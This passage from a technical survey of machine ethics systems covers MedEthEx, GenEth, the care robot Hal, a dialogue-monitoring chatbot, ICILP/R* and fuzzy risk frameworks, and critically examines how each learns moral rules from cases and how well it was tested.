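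Olson and colleagues' assistant uses the result to check, before it carries out a plan, whether the person concerned would permit it. An obligation has no more effect than a permission, so "You must share my health conditions with my children" doesn't make the assistant contact them. Their program, SocialBot, answered all 1,536 synthetic test dialogues correctly. These covered every type of conflict in the theory, but Olson and colleagues wrote the expected answers themselves and tested only one kind of action, sharing preferences. The tests confirm that the program follows the theory, but not that people mean what the theory takes them to mean.

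SocialBot doesn't assign penalties to breaches, so it can't choose the least serious one. If Karli were unconscious and a doctor asked an assistant of this kind for her prescriptions, it would refuse unless she had allowed for that situation in advance. Tummala and Inclezan's planner could disclose them and incur a penalty, but someone would first have to decide how many points to assign to a breach of her privacy.

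## Learning moral principles from ethicists' verdicts: GenEth

Few ethicists would want to set penalty points like those in Tummala and Inclezan's planner, but ethicists can often say which of two acts is better in a particular case. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built several systems that use ILP to find a general principle behind such verdicts.

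### Duties that can give way

The Andersons began with Jeremy, a program that does the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user estimates the pleasure an act would bring each person it affects, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the likelihood of that pleasure as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for each act and recommends the act with the highest total. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) gave up on this theory in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* because it can permit killing one person to save five.

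Anderson and colleagues preferred W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, duties that hold unless a stronger one overrides them in a given situation. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, not causing harm, and improving oneself. When these duties conflict, Ross's only advice is to use intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing, so they set out to learn a procedure for resolving such conflicts from cases on which ethicists agree.

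Their first attempt, MedEthEx, advises only on whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Each act gets a score from −2 to 2 on each of three duties, which are preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. A case consists of the better act's scores minus the other act's. MedEthEx learned from four such cases.

| Refused treatment | Reason for refusing | Better act | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
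|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic that would save the patient's life | long-standing religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Medicine that would ease some symptoms of a virus | false rumours about its safety | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | the patient denies having cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth | resignation, probably due to depression | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

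In the first case, accepting the patient's decision scores −2 for harm and trying again scores 2, a difference of −4. For autonomy, accepting scores 2 if the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't, while trying again always scores −1. Harm and good each have three possible levels and autonomy has two, so the dilemma has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

MedEthEx learned the principle that one should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. The principle gives exactly one answer for each of the 18 combinations, accepting the refusal in 11 and trying again in seven. It also supports Ross's view that not causing harm is a stronger duty than doing good.

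### Why not fixed weights?

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and choose the act with the higher weighted total. Anderson and colleagues reject this because fixed weights can't express how the duties relate, and their four cases rule it out. If h, g and a are the weights of harm, good and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + g) and the chemotherapy case requires h + g > a. Together these give 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

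But this result depends as much on the scale as on the ethics. A fully autonomous refusal works almost like a veto in these cases, yet it scores only one point more than a refusal based on a rumour. If it scored 8 instead of 2, the weights h = 4, g = 2 and a = 3 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The four cases therefore show that the weights have to suit the scale, but they don't rule out capturing the ethicists' judgments by weighing duties.

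*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* offers a more radical alternative to a list of duties. It argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually have only one duty, which is to satisfice expected welfare, or bring about enough of it. This would avoid the need to rank duties, but it would require measuring welfare and deciding how much is enough.

### From a reminder robot to GenEth

The Andersons next applied the approach to the care of older people in a system called EthEl, which they presented in *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008). They then put an ethical principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. As they explain in Scientific American, the robot uses it to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medication.

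*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) lists what a human overseer must enter: when the medication is due, how much harm missing it could do and after how many hours, and how much good it could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot adjusts the harm and benefit scores as time passes, so it can let a patient postpone the medication at first, when little is at stake, and alert the overseer a few hours later.

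Anderson and Anderson introduced GenEth in *GenEth* (2014) and described it again in a journal article of the same name (2018). An ethicist enters cases and says which features matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and to what degree. GenEth infers a duty to maximize a feature if it is present in the better act or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimize it if it is present in the worse act or absent from the better one. Unlike MedEthEx, GenEth does not start with a fixed list of duties or a fixed scale.

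The list of features can grow when an ethicist's verdicts contradict each other. Suppose an ethicist says that a car should take over from a driver who weaves between lanes, but not from one who weaves to avoid potholes. If both cases have the same scores, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to change a verdict, add a feature or widen the scale of an existing one. Generalists in moral philosophy similarly demand that particularists who judge two cases differently identify a relevant difference between them.

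### Learning from six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson's main example is deciding whether a car should take control from its driver. It involves five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The number for each duty is again the better act's score minus the other act's score.

| Case | Situation | Better act | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
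|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | Driver brakes for a bale of hay with another car close behind | take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
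| 5 | Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit without an excuse | take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Driver has not braked for a person ahead | take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is a positive case. GenEth produces a negative case from each by reversing the signs of the differences, because the principle must not prefer the worse act. It then searches for a principle that covers all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. A principle consists of clauses, each of which sets a lower bound on every difference. One act is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the bounds of at least one clause.

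With case 1 alone, only the first three duties are in play, and their differences can range from −2 to 2.

1. GenEth starts with the clause (−2, −2, −2), which covers every possible case.
2. The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case.
3. The principle is now (−2, −2, −1), so an act is preferable if it is at most 1 worse for autonomy.

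Case 2 adds the positive case (0, 2, −2) and the negative case (0, −2, 2), and GenEth starts again.

1. The clause (−2, −2, −2) covers all four cases.
2. Raising the bounds for lane and autonomy to −1 excludes both negative cases. It also excludes the new positive case, where the better act is 2 worse for autonomy.
3. GenEth therefore adds another clause, which also starts at (−2, −2, −2). It has to raise the bound for lane to 1, because the negative case (0, 0, −2) would meet any lower bound.
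4. The principle is now (−2, −1, −1) or (−2, 1, −2).

Case 3 adds speed and harm but needs no new clause. Case 4 widens the scales for collision and harm. After all six cases, the principle has five clauses.

| Clause | The first act is preferable if it is | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 better for lane | 2 |
| 2 | at least 1 better for collision | 4 |
| 3 | at least 1 better for harm | 3, 4, 6 |
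| 4 | at least 1 better for speed and at most 1 worse for harm | 5 |
| 5 | at most 1 worse for each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm | 1 |

GenEth keeps each clause as general as the negative cases allow, so that the principle also applies to new situations. With only six cases, the clauses can be far too general. Clause 1, for example, mentions only the lane. If a driver can either stay in the lane and hit a person or swerve and miss them, clause 1 makes staying preferable and clause 3 makes swerving preferable. The principle therefore doesn't favor sparing the person, because no ethicist had entered a case in which the two duties conflict.

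Clause 4 has a similar fault. The only training case about inexcusable speeding involves a driver far over the limit. If slight speeding scores half as much, the clause also makes the car take over from a driver barely over the limit. MedEthEx avoided this kind of mistake because its cases included both a small and a large benefit.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle doesn't cover everything a driving system would need, and they expect further cases to refine it. They chose ILP because verdicts that ethicists agree on are scarce and because each clause can be traced to the cases that produced it. A car could cite those cases to justify taking over. They report that a decision tree learned from the same cases covers fewer new examples and is harder to understand.

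GenEth is much narrower than most ILP systems, though, since its clauses can contain only lower bounds on numbers. Fixed weights also fit the six driving cases, for example 1 for collision, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm. These weights favor swerving around the person. Raising the lane weight to 5 still fits all six cases but favors hitting the person, so fixed weights would not make up for the missing case either.

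### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed to test whether a machine is intelligent by comparing its answers with a human's. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea to ethics. In their Ethical Turing Test, a principle passes if its verdicts match those of ethicists often enough.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with GenEth's principles in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with the principle on 17 questions, and a majority did on each of the other 11.

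One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who had helped to train the system and agreed with it every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, for which GenEth is guaranteed to return the verdict it was given, so agreement on these shows only that the outside ethicists share the project's verdicts. Only the 11 new questions, with 44 answers from the outside ethicists, test how well GenEth generalizes. Each dilemma has two possible acts, so random guessing would agree with the ethicists about half the time.

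The two new driving questions were also fairly close to the training cases. One was about a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit, and the other about a driver who brakes for a bale of hay, this time with no mention of a car behind. Neither involved a conflict between a person's life and staying in lane, so the test could not reveal that fault.

### Ranking more than two acts

GenEth learns from pairs of acts, but a robot usually has more than two options. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues asked whether the relations between duties are transitive but did not answer. In 2014 and again in 2015, Anderson and Anderson wrote that a principle can define a transitive relation, which divides acts into groups of equal preference and orders the groups. A robot could then sort its possible acts and perform the first.

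A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. The driving principle is not transitive, as these three acts show.

| Act | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the car takes over for no benefit | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b: the driver stays in control and changes lanes to avoid a collision | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
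| c: the driver stays in control and drives on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

- Act a is preferable to b, because it is 1 better for lane (clause 1).
- Act b is preferable to c, because it is 1 better for collision (clause 2).
- Act a is not preferable to c. It is better for nothing and 2 worse for autonomy, which even clause 5 doesn't allow.

Act b is also preferable to a, because it is better for collision, and c is also preferable to b, because it is better for lane. A preference in both directions is a tie, so b ties with both a and c. But c is preferable to a under clause 5, and a is not preferable to c. The principle therefore can't divide the acts into groups of equal preference, because b would have to be in the same group as both a and c, while c has to rank above a.

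This matters in practice because sorting programs save time by relying on transitivity. Given the list a, b, c, a program may compare a with b and b with c, find both pairs in order and stop. The car would then take control from the driver for no benefit. If the list started as c, b, a, the same program would leave the driver in control.

One remedy is to compare every pair of acts and discard any act that is strictly worse than another, which removes a and leaves b and c. This works better than making the relation transitive by adding every preference that follows from a chain of others. That would make a preferable to c by way of b, so all three acts would tie and the car could again take over for no reason. The Ethical Turing Test can't detect the original problem, because each of its questions compares only two acts.

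### Relying on agreement among ethicists

All these systems depend on ethicists agreeing about the training cases. Anderson and Anderson think such agreement is more common than it seems. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they compare hard moral questions to disasters, which get more news coverage than things that go well. They also think agreement is likely in the areas where autonomous machines will work, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. Where ethicists can't agree, Anderson and Anderson think it would be unwise to let a machine operate at all.

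This rule for deciding where to use machines is attractive because it keeps a company from settling a disputed moral question for everyone else. GenEth can also help show whether ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly they are present, or how much weight they should get.

However, it is hard to apply once a machine is in use. In the driving example, a car that declines to decide leaves the driver in control, which is one of the two disputed acts. A reminder robot that does nothing when a patient refuses a medication has in effect accepted the refusal. Designers can keep a robot out of areas that are disputed as a whole, but a robot doing uncontroversial tasks will still run into disputed cases.

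The Andersons chose medicine for MedEthEx partly because they expected more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics. They took their verdicts from a book by two bioethicists and from their own project's ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. But in the Ethical Turing Test eight years later, the dilemma that MedEthEx addresses was the most contested of the four areas. They reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that a majority agreed with the principle on every question.

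Even unanimous ethicists can be wrong. Anderson and colleagues note that respect for autonomy became a principle of medical ethics when the field moved away from a paternalistic view of patients. A system trained on an earlier consensus might have learned to keep pressing the patient who refused the antibiotic. Ethicists can correct GenEth with new cases, but somebody first has to disagree with the old verdicts, and a rule that admits only agreed cases would leave the dissenter's cases out. (Other systems, such as a care robot that learns from one human teacher during use, do not require a consensus.)

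Ethicists who agree about cases also won't necessarily agree with the principle learned from them. Six verdicts that ethicists can readily accept led to a tie between hitting a person and leaving the lane, which presumably no ethicist would accept.

### An eldercare robot with seven duties

The Andersons later used GenEth to develop a principle for an eldercare robot. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents versions of the robot in simulation and in hardware, and *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains how it decides what to do. The robot reduces what it senses to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low. A decision tree uses these facts to score six acts on seven duties, and a principle with ten clauses sorts the acts.

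In their example, the robot has reminded a patient to take a medication, the patient has refused and the battery is full. Two of the duties, which concern a lack of interaction and long periods of immobility, have scores of 0 for every act. These are the others:

| Act | Keeping commitments | Staying ready for use | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
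| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The principle ranks warning above notifying, so the robot warns the patient that it will notify the overseer. Both acts help to prevent harm, but warning interferes less with the patient's autonomy. Liao and colleagues turn each such comparison into an argument and name the clause behind it. If somebody asks why the robot didn't notify the overseer at once, the answer is that warning was possible and one clause ranks it higher.

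The ethicists' agreement supports the principle but not the scores, which come from a decision tree built from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. If that ethicist had given the act of warning a score of 0 for preventing harm, the robot would have notified the overseer immediately.

The ranking problem also gets worse with ten clauses. For example, three acts might differ only in how ready they leave the robot and how much they benefit the patient.

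| Act | Staying ready for use | Doing good |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 0 |
| z | −2 | 1 |

Under one clause, an act is preferable to another if it does at least 1 more good and is at most 3 worse for readiness. This makes y preferable to x, and z preferable to y. Under another clause, an act is preferable if it is at least 3 better for readiness and does at most 2 less good, which makes x preferable to z. None of these preferences holds in reverse, so the three acts form a cycle rather than a set of ties.

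Every ranking of these three acts puts one of them above another that is preferable to it. Discarding every act that loses a comparison would leave the robot with no options, because each of the three loses one. Fixed weights can't produce a cycle, because they give each act a single total, so the possibility of cycles is a drawback of rejecting them.

The robot's decision tree determines whether it ever faces three such acts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts allow at most 2^10 = 1,024 situations, with six acts in each, so a programmer could check them all for cycles before the robot works with patients.

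## Learning rules from a human teacher: a care robot and a customer-service chatbot

GenEth learns from ethicists before a machine goes into use. Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini, Francesca Lisi and Ivan Letteri, of the universities of L'Aquila and Bari in Italy, want a machine to keep learning while in use by asking a human teacher about cases its rules don't cover.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) argue in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* that codes of ethics are too vague to program directly. They quote a company's customer-service code, which promises that "all correspondence is easy to understand, professional and accurate". Terms like "professional" are open-textured, meaning that they cover a wide range of situations and people have to interpret them afresh in each one. A programmer could write `violation(M) :- message(M), not professional(M).`, but the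 rule is useless until somebody decides which messages are professional. The code of ethics has no intermediate rules that connect the word to anything a program can check, and Dyoub and colleagues think that experts could never write enough of them to cover every situation. People can still judge particular cases, so the group uses ILP to learn the intermediate rules from those judgments. A programmer writes the clear parts of the code of ethics in ASP by hand.

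### Taking insulin from another resident

Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, describe Hal, a robot assistant in a care home where many residents are diabetic. Carla tells Hal that Dave has insulin and asks Hal to take some of it for her. The request is new to Hal, so it consults its teacher, Robin, who asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic. If he is, losing the insulin could harm him. With Robin's help, Hal learns a rule from six labelled cases.

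| Resident | Time | Has insulin | Recorded as not diabetic | Taking the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | yes | no | unethical |
| p1 | 5 | yes | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 2 | yes | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 7 | yes | no | unethical |
| p4 | 3 | yes | yes | not unethical |
| p5 | 4 | yes | no | unethical |

These mode declarations specify what the rule may contain:

```
modeh unethical($actionName,+person,+time).
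modeb notdiabetic(+person,+time).
modeb not notdiabetic(+person,+time).
```

The dollar sign stands for a constant, here the name of the action. `notdiabetic` is a single predicate, so `not notdiabetic` means that the program can't prove that the person doesn't have diabetes. The learning system, XHAIL, then works in three steps.

1. *Abduction.* XHAIL looks for atoms that fit the head template and explain the labels. It finds three, which state that taking insulin is unethical from p1 at time 1, from p2 at time 7 and from p5 at time 4.
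2. *Deduction.* For each of these atoms, it collects every condition that the templates allow and that is true in that case. For p1 these are `person(p1)`, `time(1)` and `not notdiabetic(p1,1)`. It makes a rule from each atom and its conditions, then replaces the particular people and times with variables. The three rules are now identical.
3. *Induction.* XHAIL deletes as many rules and conditions as it can while still getting every case right. One rule is enough. The condition `not notdiabetic` has to stay, because without it the rule would also condemn the three cases that the teacher allowed.

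With shorter variable names, the result is:

```
unethical(takeInsulinFrom,P,T) :-
        person(P), time(T), not notdiabetic(P,T).
```

The rule makes it unethical to take someone's insulin unless the program shows that the person is not diabetic. If Hal has no information about Dave's health, it has to leave his insulin alone. The treatment programs, by contrast, permitted anything they could not show to be wrong. The rule is cautious because of how the teacher labelled the examples. None of the four residents is recorded as diabetic, so in all three cases labelled "unethical", there is no information on whether the resident is diabetic.

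XHAIL had very little to learn, though, because apart from the person and the time, the templates allow only three possible bodies: no condition, `notdiabetic`, or `not notdiabetic`. One case of each kind would have been enough to select `not notdiabetic`.

The templates also exclude most of what makes taking somebody's medicine wrong. No mode declaration includes consent or ownership, so neither can appear in the rule. If Dave isn't diabetic and is keeping the insulin for his wife, the rule lets Hal take it while he sleeps. If he is diabetic, has a month's supply and offers Carla a dose that she urgently needs, the rule forbids Hal to fetch it. Robin can't correct this by labelling more cases. If Robin adds a case in which a non-diabetic resident refuses to part with the insulin, and labels taking it unethical, the templates can't distinguish it from the three cases that Robin allowed. No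 rule can then fit all the labels until somebody adds a predicate for consent.

### A positive test two days ago

Hal's other lesson is about COVID-19. Dave asks Hal to help him get to the bar for a coffee, and Robin explains that it would be unethical for Dave to leave his room if he has tested positive. This lesson also has six cases.

| Resident | Time | Positive test recorded | Goes out | Label |
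|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | no | yes | not unethical |
| p1 | 2 | yes | yes | unethical |
| p1 | 3 | no | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 4 | no | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 5 | yes | no | not unethical |
| p2 | 6 | yes | yes | unethical |

This is the learned rule:

```
unethical(goout,P,T) :-
        positive(P,T), goout(P,T), person(P), time(T).
```

The training facts and the mode declarations use `positiveCovid` for the test result, but the printed rule uses `positive`. No fact has that name, so the rule never applies and Hal would take an infected resident to the bar. This is probably a copying error, because the rules from the deduction step use the right name.

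Even with the name corrected, the rule doesn't cover the example Dyoub and colleagues use to illustrate it. Sara asks Hal to help her go down to the gym, and Hal refuses because it tested her two days earlier and the result was positive. But the rule requires the positive result and the outing to have the same time T, so it doesn't apply if the program contains `positiveCovid(sara,1)` and Sara wants to go out at time 3.

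The obvious remedy, a rule that carries a fact forward until some event ends it, like the one in Berreby and colleagues' treatment program, would contradict the training data here. Resident p1 tests positive at time 2, and the teacher allows an outing at time 3 with no negative test in between. The teacher may have meant that p1 had recovered, but the program cannot distinguish recovery from the lack of a repeat test. Missing information also has the opposite effect from the one it has in the insulin rule, since a resident who has never taken a test is free to go out.

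### Monitoring a customer-service chat

The group's chatbot monitor checks what a company's chatbot or employee tells customers. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) follows one exchange through the monitor.

1. A customer asks, "what are the features of ProductX?" The chatbot answers that ProductX is environmentally friendly.
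2. A software agent copies the answer from the chat window.
3. Another agent translates it into the predicate `environmentally_friendly(productX)`.
4. An evaluation agent adds this to its knowledge base and runs the solver clingo.
5. A monitoring agent sends the chatbot or employee a warning if the answer was unethical.

The knowledge base already lists this claim as a sensitive slogan. It also contains a learned rule:

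```
unethical(A) :- sensitiveSlogan(A), not relevant(A), answer(A).
```

It is unethical to use a sensitive slogan that isn't relevant to the customer's request. The program has no information about relevance, so it concludes that the answer is unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the solver withdraws the verdict. The warning arrives after the customer has read the answer, although Dyoub and colleagues note that such a system could also block answers in advance.

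The translation step is fragile. The translator is a small Prolog program, and Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, report that it can handle only a few kinds of English sentence and a small vocabulary. An employee who called the product "kind to the planet" would probably get past it. (Later systems give this job to language models.)

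The slogan is also arguably relevant, since the customer asked about the product's features and being environmentally friendly could be one of them. The learned rule replaces the question of whether an answer is honest with the narrower questions of whether it is a sensitive slogan and whether it is relevant. That is some progress, but "relevant" is open-textured too, and no rule in the example defines it.

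The slogan rule comes from the 2019 paper, in which XHAIL learned it in 1.671 seconds from five cases. Only one case is a real sentence, and the others are placeholders called `xxx`, `yyy`, `zzz` and `eee`. The three unethical answers are all sensitive and irrelevant, and the two acceptable ones are neither. Either condition alone would separate the cases, and since XHAIL selects shorter rules over longer ones, it should have dropped one condition. To justify both, the trainer would need a sensitive slogan that is relevant, such as the same claim made to a customer who asks about the environment, and an irrelevant remark that is harmless, such as a comment on the weather.

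### When the monitor has no verdict

If the answer set contains neither `ethical` nor `unethical` for an answer, the evaluation agent prompts a human expert to label the answer and supply the information needed for learning. A learner called ILED then produces a rule, the agent saves it, and clingo evaluates the answer again.

This is a sensible response to a new kind of manipulation, but most of what a customer-service agent writes is innocent. "ProductX weighs two kilograms" matches no rule about slogans, so the expert would have to label it. The environmental claim has the same problem once it is relevant, because the solver withdraws `unethical` without having any reason to conclude `ethical`. The printed example has no rule that concludes `ethical` at all. A programmer could add one:

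```
ethical(A) :- answer(A), not unethical(A).
```

Every answer would then have a verdict, and the monitor would never consult the expert again. It would approve any manipulation that its rules did not yet cover. Learning rules for `ethical` as well is probably the better solution. This would gradually reduce the number of questions, but it takes many more labels.

ILED, an incremental version of XHAIL, revises its current rules as each new batch of cases arrives instead of starting again. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) show how this works for advertising claims.

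| Case | Answer | Label | Afterwards, an answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | has supporting evidence | not unethical | it lacks evidence |
| 3 | exploits emotions and spreads a false belief ("without our product you become fat") | unethical | it lacks evidence |
| 4 | exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |

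After the first case, ILED learns that every possible answer is unethical, because this is the shortest rule that fits. The second case makes ILED add a condition to the rule. A chatbot that used its rules from the first day could not give any answer until somebody showed it an acceptable one.

Dyoub and colleagues want the chatbot to learn that evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is wrong. In the fourth case, however, the trainer labels an answer that exploits emotions as acceptable because it spreads no false belief, and the learned rules then permit frightening customers with something true. The trainer perhaps had a harmless appeal to emotion in mind, but the predicate `exploitEmotions` doesn't distinguish such an appeal from manipulation.

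### Too few cases to learn from, or to test on

Dyoub and colleagues tested the chatbot monitor on "a very small set of examples" and call scarce data one of their main challenges. Machine ethics is a young field with few datasets, and privacy concerns make real conversations about sensitive matters hard to obtain. The team put a web application online to collect unethical scenarios from the public. They also had to write the mode declarations by hand and hope to automate this step.

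ILP can learn from few examples, and six cases may be enough to find a rule, but testing that rule still requires new cases. Neither the care-robot paper nor the paper on the monitor reports how often the learned rules agree with a person on cases outside the training data. GenEth's test with five ethicists had faults, but it did include 11 new questions.

Dyoub and colleagues suggest that one could instead prove that the system behaves correctly, once somebody has specified what moral customer service is. But specifying it is the difficulty they started from. If people could state the code precisely enough for a proof, a programmer could write it as rules and the system would not need to learn them.

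Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues still focus on cases in their more recent *Towards practical ethics for AI* (2026). They review about two decades of machine ethics and suggest that norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations and evolve over time. They also propose a modular framework for deriving practical rules from experience, with case studies from medicine. Such norms will depend on who teaches them. Robin is Hal's only teacher, so if Robin is wrong about a case, nobody else is there to correct the mistake.

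### When the labels conflict

ILED fails if two teachers give opposite labels to the same case, because it repairs a rule by adding conditions, and no condition can separate two cases with identical facts. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) introduces ICILP/R*, a learner built to handle such conflicts.

Their example is a chatbot for teenagers' mental health. A teenager writes, "I am so sad, I want to die." Most of us would want the chatbot to restrain the teenager, but some of the people who train it might recommend encouragement, perhaps maliciously. ICILP/R* gives each candidate rule a score, which is the number of examples that support it minus the number that conflict with it, and keeps the rule with the higher score. In the test it kept this one:

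```
decision(restraint,X) :- want_to_die(X), input(X).
```

Wang and colleagues call the rule ethical because it agrees with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. But the learning process doesn't use Asimov's laws. If m people recommend restraint and n recommend encouragement for the same message, the two rules score m − n and n − m, so the majority decides which rule the chatbot learns. Three malicious trainers would outvote two responsible ones and teach the chatbot to encourage suicide. A fixed constraint against encouraging suicide would be much safer than a score.

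Voting also hides the reason for a disagreement. In GenEth, the ethicist resolves conflicting verdicts, because the cases may differ in a way that nobody has recorded. ICILP/R* instead discards the labels that lose the vote. This is right when a label is malicious, but it would also discard the objection of a teacher who had noticed something the others missed.

The ethical test consists of this one sentence. Wang and colleagues ran larger tests on data unrelated to ethics. In one, they took 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, a collection of surveillance videos in which people meet, fight or move together, and mislabeled a small share of them. The F1 score combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

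| Share of inconsistent labels | F1 on training data | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.984 | 0.933 |
| 0.2% | 0.896 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 0.836 | 0.664 |

ICILP/R* did much better than two simpler ways of making ILED tolerate conflicts, but its test score still fell by more than a quarter when about 1% of the labels were wrong. Moral labels from the public would surely conflict more often than that.

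On five tasks of dividing sentences into phrases, ICILP/R* had an average F1 of 0.748, against 0.733 for INSPIRE. On recognizing events in the full CAVIAR data, it scored 0.85, below FastLAS but above ILASP3 and OLED. The CAVIAR comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier publications and left out their own results on test sets whose labels they considered inconsistent. The main advantage of ICILP/R* is that it learns incrementally and, unlike FastLAS and ILASP3, does not need penalties for individual examples in advance.

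### Harms that come in degrees

All the rules so far treat a moral feature as present or absent, so a slogan is either relevant or irrelevant, although people would often call it somewhat relevant. The Italian group has recently started using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write fuzzy rules about ethical risk and check them with fuzzy Petri nets, diagrams that trace how conclusions pass from one rule to the next.

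*ff4ERA* (2025) presents a fuzzy framework for scoring ethical risks and applies it to the dilemma that MedEthEx addressed. A patient refuses her medicine, and a care robot must decide whether to accept this or try again. The inputs are ratings from 1 to 10. A severity of 5 is "high" to degree 0 and a severity of 10 to degree 1. The degree rises linearly in between, so a severity of 8 is high to degree (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. Under one rule, the risk of physical harm is high if severity, blood pressure or temperature is high. The system takes the largest degree for "or", so with blood pressure high to degree 0.25 and temperature to degree 0.75, the risk is high to degree 0.75. The system combines this with the results of the other rules into a single risk level of 78%.

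It then multiplies each risk level by a degree of certainty and a weight for the importance of that kind of risk.

| Risk | Level | Certainty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

Physical harm is by far the largest concern, so preventing it should come first. The scores do not yet determine which action to take, because the framework rates the situation as a whole and does not compare accepting the refusal with trying again. The group is still working on a complete decision system.

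Multiplying by certainty means that less certainty lowers the score, which is odd because the insulin rule makes Hal more careful when it has less information. If the expert had no confidence in the rule about physical harm, the score for harm would be 0, however ill the patient was. The autonomy score is odder still. Its 0.648 is the certainty that the risk is *low*, so complete certainty would raise the score from 4.57 to 7.05. It would make more sense to report the certainty separately, or to raise the score when the evidence is poor.

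*ff4ERA* also requires that a higher input never lower the risk score, but its own example violates this requirement. As severity rises from low to medium, the score for physical harm falls before rising again. The patient's temperature already makes the risk high, but medium severity triggers another rule that rates the risk as medium, which lowers the average. The paper proposes adjusting the boundaries between low, medium and high.

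The weights come from a single imaginary expert, who compares the risks in pairs. The expert's weights and certainties influence the scores more than anything the robot measures. A consistency check on the comparisons gives 0.69, far above the accepted limit of 0.10, but this is due to arithmetic errors. The recalculated figure is about 0.03, which is within the limit.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use degrees for a smaller decision, whether a care robot should open the curtains. The robot should open them on request unless the user is undressed, but should open them even then if she is highly distressed. The user rates how far each kind of clothing makes her dressed, for example 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 1 for a dress and 0.1 for socks, with a second pair of socks adding nothing. She also sets a threshold, such as 0.8. A top and trousers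 add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed.

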